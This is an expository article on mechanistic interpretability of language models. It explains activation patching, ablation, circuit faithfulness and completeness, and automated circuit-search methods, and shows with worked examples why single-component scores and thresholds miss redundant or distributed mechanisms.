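# Language-model mechanisms with no small set of critical components

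## Patching, circuits and what makes a component critical

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of their work on language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text, follows the same method. A researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and removes or replaces parts of the model one at a time. The researcher then explains the behaviour by the few parts that break it when removed or replaced.

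For some behaviours, removing any single component changes almost nothing, but removing many together destroys the behaviour. The best-studied case is factual recall, which seems to draw on many layers at once. Such a behaviour may have no small group of critical components, or several interchangeable groups. The usual experiment, which removes one component at a time, cannot show which is true.

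### One running sum

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The picture of that stack which most interpretability researchers use comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors. A layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After $L$ layers the stream at one position is

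$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). A final matrix turns the rescaled $x_L$ into logits, one score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted average of transformed vectors from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used for many of the classic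 results, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, so it has 144 heads in total.

The formula makes the model look more additive than it is. Every $a$ and $m$ is a nonlinear function of the stream at the point where the component reads it, so removing an early term also changes the later ones.

Researchers often draw a model as a graph. Each component (a head, an MLP layer or, at a finer grain, a neuron) is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first's output is part of the second's input. Since all components add to the same sum, each has an edge to every component in later layers. An experimenter can intervene on a node, which changes what every later component receives from it, or on a single edge, which changes what only one later component receives.

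### Three runs on one prompt

Activation patching is the standard intervention. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input, and patching overwrites that activation with its value from a different run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with two landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores the activations.
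2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records how strongly it favours "Rome" over "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the stored Eiffel Tower value.

If "Paris" becomes more likely in the third run, the component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating the third run for every component gives each one a score. The scores reflect only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so components that handle those shared features get low scores, however much the model needs them.

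The procedure above is denoising, in which the experimenter puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and looks for what restores the answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to find what breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric. For example, suppose a later component needs input from both A and B (an AND gate). Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If input from either A or B is enough (an OR gate), denoising one restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect.

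*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output in the third run to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. That inference is wrong for an AND gate, because the information was in A but A alone was not enough to change the output.

Positive results are also easy to overinterpret, because a successful denoising patch doesn't show that the patched component could do the task alone. A component in layer 10 of the clean run computed its output from the clean outputs of layers 1 to 9, so copying its output into the corrupted run also carries over the effects of those earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore take a successful denoising patch to reveal a cross-section of the mechanism.

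Ablation removes a component's contribution, normally from a clean run, and its variants differ in what they insert instead. Zero ablation inserts zeros, and mean ablation inserts the component's average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation inserts the component's value on another input, so it is the same operation as noising. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in practice and point out that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set. If a head signals "a name comes next" on every reference sentence, the average preserves that signal and the head looks less important than it is.

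Researchers can also corrupt the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of its key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods pick out different heads on the same task, and they suspect that the noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

### Measuring the damage

Every one of these experiments needs a number for how much the output changed. The commonest is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one:

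$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect of a patch so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Logits are a suitable measure of a component's effect because they are close to a linear function of the residual stream. A component that adds a given vector therefore shifts the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other components do. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. This matters for a mechanism made of many small contributions, because measuring probability or accuracy can make whichever component happens to change the answer look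 responsible for the whole effect.

The logit difference has a weakness of its own. A patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions lowers the wrong answer's logit, which looks like partial recovery. It also ignores every token except the two under comparison. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P) = \sum_{y} P_{\text{clean}}(y)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(y)}{P(y)}$$

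It is zero only if the two distributions match, and it penalises a change in either direction. But it also penalises changes unrelated to the task.

### The indirect object task

Much of the vocabulary for judging an explanation comes from Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads, which detect that "John" occurs twice, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining name. Three "name mover" heads do most of the copying. When the researchers knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They labelled eight of these as backup name movers,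 a count that depends partly on their choice to include only heads with an effect above 2%.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

The 26 heads are a circuit, a subgraph of the model that a researcher proposes as the explanation of a behaviour. Wang and colleagues test a circuit $C$ by letting it compute normally while mean-ablating every attention head outside it. $F(C)$ is the resulting average logit difference, and $F(M)$ is that of the full model $M$. The circuit is faithful if the two are close. For the IOI circuit, the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's score.

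Raw gaps are hard to compare across tasks. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore measure faithfulness as a fraction, with $m$ for the chosen output measure and $\emptyset$ for the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated:

$$\phi(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than ablating everything.

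Studies differ in what they count as "the circuit alone." *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two conventions. One keeps only the edges that the search selected, while the other keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. The looser convention raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a high score under it may depend heavily on edges outside the proposed circuit.

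A faithful circuit can also be incomplete, whichever convention is used to measure faithfulness. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running in parallel into an OR gate. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. A completeness test removes the circuit, keeps the rest of the model, and checks whether the behaviour collapses. If the circuit is complete, the score that Marks and colleagues write as $\phi(M\setminus C)$ should be near 0. With $C_1$ removed, $C_2$ still produces the behaviour, so the score stays near 1.

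Wang and colleagues ask for more. Under their definition the circuit and the model must keep matching whatever subset $K$ of the circuit one removes from both, so that

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K\subseteq C$. There are far too many subsets to try them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences for the IOI circuit, but a greedy search for the worst case found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original score. By the strict standard, then, even this very detailed circuit is incomplete. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prefer the simpler removal test because sampling too few subsets can mislead, and "completeness" has that simpler sense from here on.

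### The three tests for a critical set

Critical components, in the sense that the recipe at the start assumes, form a small set $S$ that passes three tests:

- It suffices alone: $\phi(S)\approx 1$.
- Its removal destroys the behaviour: $\phi(M\setminus S)\approx 0$.
- Each member matters: for every $v$ in $S$, $\phi(S\setminus\{v\})$ falls well below $\phi(S)$.

There are no agreed cut-offs for "critical" or "small", and published standards differ a lot. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), for instance, counts a circuit as necessary if ablating its heads decreases performance, which is a much weaker requirement than destroying the behaviour. "Small" is just as loosely defined, and a set's size depends on whether one counts heads, neurons or edges.

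Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a set that passes the third test locally minimal, and they show with a toy network that such a set can still contain unnecessary components. The network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines its nodes by exclusive-or so that the output equals $x_2$. A set of three nodes that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$ is faithful because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one node makes the set unfaithful, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a single node that is faithful on its own. Ruling this out requires testing the removal of groups of nodes as well as individual ones.

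### Three ways for a critical set to be missing

The statement "there is no sparse critical set" can describe quite different models, depending on which test fails.

**No small set suffices.** The behaviour needs a large part of the network, and every small circuit scores well below the full model. This can be true even when removing a small set breaks the behaviour. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models judge whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person or a thing. Removing 20 top-ranked edges pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. But to reach 85% faithfulness, a circuit needed 1.74% of all edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models.

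Removing twenty edges is enough to break the behaviour, but producing it takes far more than twenty. One reason may be that the connection from the input to the first MLP layer is among the most important edges. Zhang and Nanda note that this layer strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task, so cutting its input may do general damage and reveal little about animacy. Finding a small set of edges whose removal breaks a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is small.

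**Many small sets suffice, so none is necessary.** This is the model with $C_1$ and $C_2$, extended to any number of copies. Each copy passes the first test but fails the second. Hadad and colleagues prove more generally that if adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it, then any set whose removal destroys the behaviour must contain at least one component from every faithful circuit. If there are ten faithful circuits and no two share a component, destroying the behaviour requires removing at least ten components.

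The condition can fail in real models. The IOI circuit includes two heads that make the right answer less likely, so adding components can worsen performance. The condition fails outright in the exclusive-or network. The node that outputs $x_2$ is sufficient alone, and so is a separate pair of nodes, yet removing either set from the full network stops the network from working.

The circuits also have to be disjoint, or nearly so. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models (open models of different sizes) and found that structurally different circuits did the same computation, so a search does not return a unique answer. But in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The results leave open whether this core is itself a critical set.

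**Every single effect is small while the joint effect is large.** Let $\Delta(S) = F(M) - F(M\setminus S)$ be the drop in score when an experimenter ablates the set $S$ of components. The claim is that $\Delta(\{v\})$ is small for each component $v$, but $\Delta(S)$ is large for some big set $S$. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out any one MLP layer after the first in GPT-2 small had little effect on the IOI task, but knocking out all eleven together took the logit difference from about 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. This result is at best suggestive, because eleven of twelve MLP layers is most of the model's MLP computation, and a model without them would probably fail at nearly anything.

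Small effects from ablating single heads are also consistent with the other two possibilities. Consider two made-up models, each with a logit difference of 3. In the first, a hundred heads contribute 0.03 each, which Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate. In the second, either of two heads can supply the whole 3, and having both adds nothing, which is an OR gate. Ablating one head lowers the logit difference by 0.03 in the first model and by nothing in the second. With ordinary measurement noise, or any threshold above 0.03, these results look the same. Running two heads with the rest ablated distinguishes the models, because the best pair yields 0.06 in the first and 3 in the second.

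## Why single-component scores and edge thresholds miss distributed computation

Most searches for critical components rest on an assumption that researchers seldom spell out: a component matters as much as the output changes when it alone is ablated. Call this the node-importance principle. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the usual formula. If $L(M)$ is the model's loss on a task (its average error), the importance of component $v$ is

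$$\Delta(\{v\}) = L(M\setminus\{v\}) - L(M)$$

This is the single effect from the previous section, with a loss in place of a score.

Scoring components one at a time and discarding those below a threshold can miss distributed computation in two unrelated ways. Removing one component may change how much the others matter, so the individual effects don't add up to the joint effect. Or the individual effects may add up exactly, but each is so small that the threshold discards them all. Most of the published discussion concerns interactions, but thresholds may be the bigger problem when a mechanism is truly distributed.

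Ablating a single component can also overstate its importance. Li and Janson point out that an ablation deletes information that later components need, and that the inserted value can also mislead those components, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replaced each component's output with a constant trained to do the least harm. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under this ablation was 33% of its loss under mean ablation, 18% under resample ablation and 11% under zero ablation. So for a typical head or MLP layer, most of the importance measured under the other three methods was harm from the inserted value.

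### Adding up single effects and interactions

A standard piece of combinatorics, the Möbius decomposition, shows exactly what single effects leave out. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use it in their work on finding backup heads. It splits the joint effect of ablating a set $S$ into one term for every non-empty subset $T$ of $S$:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I_T, \qquad I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,\Delta(A)$$

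For a single component, $I_{\{a\}}$ is just its single effect. For two, the formula gives

$$I_{\{a,b\}} = \Delta(\{a,b\}) - \Delta(\{a\}) - \Delta(\{b\})$$

which is whatever the joint ablation does beyond the sum of the two separate ones. Single-component scores supply only the terms with one member.

Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, together produce a logit difference of 3. The numbers depend on how they combine:

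| How $a$ and $b$ combine | Ablate $a$ | Ablate $b$ | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (each supplies 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Redundant (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Conjunctive (both are needed) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The single-component effects sum to the correct total only in the additive case. They sum to 0 in the redundant case and to 6, twice the correct total, in the conjunctive case.

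Testing pairs as well as single components still misses mechanisms with more than two interchangeable components. With three, ablating any one or two of them changes nothing, so the whole effect appears only in the three-way term. With ten, it appears only in the ten-way term. Testing all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is feasible, but testing all of their roughly $2\times10^{43}$ subsets is not.

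In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) call a joint effect superadditive if it is larger than the sum of the single effects, and subadditive if it is smaller. The IOI circuit contains a superadditive case. When Gong and colleagues ablated its three name mover heads together with the eight backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects, so nearly half of it came from interactions.

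### Pruning in sequence and ranking by gradient

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the manual search for a circuit into an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the whole graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries the incoming edges one after another, replacing what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

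$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. The test measures the extra damage on top of all earlier removals, so it does take some interactions into account. On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

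ACDC is slow because it needs to run the model at least once for every edge. Attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all patches at once. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that the method treats the model as a linear function of its activations near one prompt, so it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the estimates. Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

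*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the shortcut to edges, under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, with $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ as the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$ and $m$ as the output measure, the score is

$$g(e) = (z_u^* - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v\, m(x)$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks edges by the absolute values of their scores and keeps the top $k$. Each score applies to the intact model, and EAP does not recalculate it after removing other edges. Nanda says that the method neglects interaction terms and recommends using it to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check by other means.

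It is unclear how much this matters for factual recall. Nanda expected the approximation to fail where a few MLP layers matter a lot. He guessed that it might be fine where many MLP layers matter and most of them operate away from the flat parts of their nonlinearities and don't depend much on one another. On IOI, it matched exact patching well for heads and most layers, but poorly for the first MLP layer.

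Bayat Makou and colleagues directly compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Neglected interactions and errors in the gradient estimates are both plausible causes of this gap.

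### Forty equal edges

A made-up example shows what each procedure does with a distributed mechanism. Forty equal edges run into one component, and removing any $k$ of them gives a KL loss of $0.0001k^2$. The threshold is 0.002.

If we score each of the forty edges separately in the intact model, removing any one causes a loss of 0.0001, a twentieth of the threshold, so we remove them all. Removing all forty together causes a loss of $0.0001\times 40^2 = 0.16$, eighty times the threshold.

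ACDC's sequential rule does better. Once $k$ edges are gone, removing one more costs

$$0.0001\big[(k+1)^2 - k^2\big] = 0.0001(2k+1)$$

The tenth removal raises the loss by 0.0019, which is below the threshold. The eleventh would raise it by 0.0021, which is above the threshold, so ACDC keeps that edge and the remaining twenty-nine. The resulting circuit has thirty edges and a loss of 0.01, which is good by the usual standards. But the ten discarded edges contributed exactly as much as the thirty that stayed, and ACDC removed them only because it tested them first. A different testing order could have removed any of the about 848 million possible sets of ten edges.

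Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting of the algorithm and report that it changed the results in one of their cases. By default, ACDC visits inputs from later layers first. In the example, it would therefore discard the edges from the latest layers and keep those from the earliest, and a researcher might conclude that the mechanism is in the early layers. Repeating the search in the same order would give the same thirty edges, so the result would look reproducible.

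The number of edges in the circuit is just as uninformative, since it depends directly on the threshold:

| Threshold | Edges dropped | Edges kept | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 35 | 0.0025 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 30 | 0.01 |
| 0.004 | 20 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 0.006 | 30 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.008 | 40 | 0 | 0.16 |

At a threshold of 0.006, two searches run in different orders could return circuits that share no edges, so low overlap between circuits doesn't by itself show that a model has several mechanisms.

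The square in this example is what KL divergence normally produces. Suppose each edge shifts the logits by the same small vector $d$. Removing $k$ of them shifts the logits by $kd$, and for small shifts

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

with the variance taken over possible next tokens, weighted by their clean probabilities. So a mechanism that is perfectly additive in logits is strongly superadditive in KL. In the Möbius decomposition, the forty single effects contribute $40\times 0.0001 = 0.004$ and the 780 pairs contribute $780\times 0.0002 = 0.156$. Over 97% of the loss lies in interaction terms that would vanish if one measured logits instead. Whether components "interact" is partly a fact about the measure.

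Switching to logits doesn't fix the search, though. Suppose each edge adds 0.05 to the logit difference and the threshold is 0.1. Each removal then lowers the logit difference by 0.05, however many edges are already gone. Since every drop is below the threshold, ACDC removes all forty edges and the logit difference falls by 2. Under KL, sequential pruning stopped in time only because each removal raised the divergence by more than the one before. This may be one reason ACDC did worse on IOI when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference.

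EAP has the opposite problem with KL. KL is at its minimum when nothing is ablated, so $0.0001k^2$ has zero slope at $k=0$, every gradient there is zero, and every edge scores zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* notes this failure and uses task-specific measures such as the logit difference. With the logit difference, all forty edges get the same correct score, but a top-20 list contains an arbitrary half of them, or none if twenty edges elsewhere score slightly higher.

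*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) criticises earlier scores for ignoring whether other edges are present, and instead optimises over all edges together by training an adjustable on-off mask for each one. In CodeLlama-13B, a far larger model than such searches usually handle, it found circuits that matched the full model's performance with 0.04% of the edges. This is evidence that some behaviours have small sufficient circuits. But joint optimisation can't determine which of forty equal edges belong. Minimising the KL loss plus a penalty of 0.002 per retained edge again drops ten edges and keeps thirty, and every choice of thirty is equally good. The choice is arbitrary because the objective favours small circuits, so a better search would not fix it.

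### Which intervention finds which gate

Chen and colleagues offer the most systematic account of what these searches miss. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, each with several sender components feeding one receiver. Their central result extends the asymmetry between noising and denoising to whole searches, and gives the direction of patching that recovers the full set of senders:

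| Gate | Noising (corrupting a clean run) | Denoising (restoring a corrupted run) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all senders | one or none |
| OR | one or none | all senders |
| ADDER | all senders | all senders |

When two senders feed an OR gate, a search that uses noising finds one of them or neither, depending on the method. ACDC can remove the first sender it tests without any loss, but must then keep the second, so the result depends on the order of testing. Edge Pruning also keeps one sender, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. EAP finds neither because it scores each sender while the other is still active.

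Chen and colleagues tested this in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads, each of which adds a fixed number to an input $x$. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, makes the pair an AND gate, because the output is 1 only if both heads add their 1. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ makes the pair an OR gate. In the ADDER gate, one head adds 1 and the other adds 1.5. All three search methods gave the predicted results.

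The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate. Since most published searches use noising, they tend to find faithful but incomplete circuits. Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates.

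They tested the labels in GPT-2 small on IOI by removing one or two edges into the same receiver, thirty times for each receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. They then compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on three tasks. At equal size, removing circuits found with both noising and denoising hurt the model more than removing circuits found with noising alone, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. At 1,000 edges on IOI, noising-only circuits differed from one another by more edges on average than combined circuits, about 22 more for ACDC and about 90 more for Edge Pruning.

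This is good evidence about redundancy, but the ADDER row of the table depends on an unstated condition, that each addend's effect exceeds the threshold. According to the proof, removing one of two addends leaves a "significantly smaller" sum, so both directions detect it. That is true for addends of 1 and 1.5. But with forty equal addends, removing one from a clean run or restoring one in a corrupted run changes the sum by only 2.5% of its full value. If the threshold is above 2.5%, scoring one addend at a time misses all forty in both directions, and they get no label. Denoising still works for OR gates with any number of senders, because restoring any one of them recovers the full effect.

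Chen and colleagues come close to conceding this point when they add a correction to the score that checks their labels, because the effects of ADDER and OR edges can both become "marginally small" in large circuits. Their labels also depend on where the two searches stop. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, ADDER edges get labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of edges. These problems matter more because they found that ADDER gates contribute most to the output and often draw on MLP layers.

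### Two rocks and a bottle

Philosophers of causation studied redundancy long before interpretability researchers did. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and it breaks. If both rocks hit at once and either one alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined, and neither throw passes the test "without this, no effect". If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, her throw preempts his.

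Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablation studies have both problems because they rest on the same counterfactual test. Redundant neurons don't have to be exact copies. Two neurons can feed a third whose response flattens out at high input, so either one alone brings it close to its ceiling. Suppose the third neuron's output is the logistic function $\sigma$ of its input, which is −2 at baseline and rises by 5 for each of the two neurons. The output is $\sigma(8)\approx 1.00$ with both, $\sigma(3)\approx 0.95$ with one and $\sigma(-2)\approx 0.12$ with neither. Ablating one neuron lowers the output by 0.05, and ablating both lowers it by 0.88.

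Backup heads are the standard case of preemption in language models. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the primary component and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it takes over fully, ablating the primary also changes nothing. In the IOI circuit, single ablation even ranks the backup heads above the primary ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.74 for the backup name movers and 0.14 for the primary ones. When they held later components at their ordinary values to prevent compensation, the primary heads had the larger effect, 1.16 to 0.60. The 0.74 also suggests that "backup" is an imprecise name, because a head that did nothing until the primary failed would have scored near zero. Gong and colleagues prove that such a fully dormant head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one by any score that uses only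 the intact model's activations, gradients and single ablations.

Effects in a network vary by degree, so one could object that this argument depends on a yes-or-no notion of cause. Mueller replies that researchers turn degrees back into yes or no when they apply a threshold and draw a circuit. That seems right, and the forty edges show how much can be lost at that step.

But Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller writes that several causes of one effect will usually add up, so researchers can measure each one's contribution and discover it. Chen and colleagues' ADDER result rests on the same assumption. With enough prompts, a contribution of 0.0001 is measurable in principle, but a search with a threshold of 0.002 still discards it.

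Thresholds based on effects on the final output can also hide how a component gets its input. Mueller re-examined a circuit that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia 70M for continuing numbered lists, in which a layer 3 feature for "the next number" had no incoming edges. Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. These features affect the layer 3 feature, which affects the answer, but their own effect on the answer was too weak for the original search to detect. Keeping every such local dependency would make the graph unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping only some.

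### Scores that cancel across positions

A head or MLP layer runs at every token position, but most automated searches give each edge one score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) shows that summing edge attribution patching (EAP) scores across positions distorts the ranking of edges in two directions. An edge that strongly helps the right answer at one position and strongly hurts it at another can have a total near zero. An edge with a modest effect at many positions can also outrank one with a decisive effect at a single position.

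To see how often scores cancel across positions, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI twice, once by summing signed scores over positions and once by summing absolute values, which cannot cancel. The two lists differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method on different samples of prompts. A similar comparison for overestimation, which replaced the sum over positions with the largest single value, gave 17.5% against 3.6%.

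Scoring an edge as one unit across the whole prompt can make a circuit look smaller or larger than the mechanism. It can look smaller because an edge's effects at different positions can cancel, which hides edges that matter. It can look larger because the search has to include an edge at every position even when it matters at only one. On the Greater-Than task, scoring positions separately gave circuits of similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges, so some of the apparent spread in earlier circuits came from scoring all positions together.

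### How much of the total a circuit captures

If a ranking is sound and the trouble lies in the cut, it makes sense to ask how much importance the cut throws away. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measure this directly. They sort the absolute edge scores for one prompt from largest to smallest, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and compute the share of the total that falls inside a circuit $C$ of about $m$ edges:

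$$R(m) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in C} s_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} s_\ell}$$

They also compute the average rank of the score mass, $\mu = \sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell / \sum_\ell s_\ell$. If one edge has all the importance, $\mu$ is 1. If forty edges share the importance equally, $\mu$ is 20.5, and a ten-edge circuit captures a quarter of the total.

Across prompts for three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, a larger $\mu$ went with a smaller captured share, and a smaller share went with worse faithfulness. Scores were most spread out on prompts where the model only weakly preferred the right answer. Faithfulness is worse on these prompts partly because its formula divides by the size of that preference. On one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 in larger circuits. Wu and colleagues therefore regard most of the variation between prompts as harmless.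 They did not set out to test for distributed mechanisms, and their results are correlations.

The captured share is useful to report beside any circuit, because an edge count alone doesn't distinguish a 100-edge circuit that holds 95% of the score mass from one that holds 30%. But scores of opposite sign both increase the total, and two edges in a chain each get credit for the same signal. Like the separate edge scores it adds up, the share also misses redundancy. Wu and colleagues' improved gradient score provably ranks the branches of a sum by their individual effects, which EAP-IG does not always do, but even a perfect ranking of individual effects doesn't show how the branches interact.

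### Shapley values

A method from game theory gives each component a share of the interactions as well. Ablate all the components one at a time in some order, note how much further damage each causes when its turn comes, and average over all possible orders. The average is the component's Shapley value. With $m$ components, and $P_v^{\pi}$ for the set that comes before $v$ in the order $\pi$,

$$\phi_v = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\Delta(P_v^{\pi}\cup\{v\}) - \Delta(P_v^{\pi})\Big]$$

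*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applies the same formula to a classifier whose inputs are measurements of attention heads, without ablating the heads themselves. *Mechanist* (2026) lists the axioms that characterise the value. The most important here is local accuracy, which requires the components' values to add up to the total effect.

In terms of the Möbius decomposition, each interaction is split equally among its members:

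$$\phi_v = \sum_{T \ni v} \frac{I_T}{|T|}$$

Each of the forty edges gets its single effect of 0.0001 plus half of each of its 39 pair interactions, for a total of $0.0001 + 39\times 0.0001 = 0.004$. This is forty times the single effect and twice the threshold, so all forty edges stay. The values sum to 0.16, as they should.

Shapley values identify every component that takes part, but one drawback is that they cannot show how the components combine. In the table of two components with a joint effect of 3, both components get a Shapley value of 1.5 in the additive, redundant and conjunctive cases. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has a backup still has to compare single and joint ablations.

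The more obvious drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the effect of every subset, which is infeasible for 144 heads, let alone 32,000 edges, so in practice researchers sample random orders. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024), which uses the method to relate attention heads to grammatical phenomena, approximates the values in a similar way. One random order of 144 heads takes 144 model runs per batch of prompts, about as many as ablating each head once on its own, so a thousand orders take a thousand times as many. Few orders may be enough when the effects are smooth. In the forty-edge example, the damage from removing a given edge ranges from 0.0001 to 0.0079 depending on when it is removed, and a hundred orders would estimate its average to within about 6%.

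In many of those runs, the model is also badly damaged. Half the time, a component comes in the second half of the order, when most of the others are already gone, and Li and Janson's spoofing problem is presumably worst in these cases. The resulting value averages the component's effects in the working model and in badly damaged versions of it.

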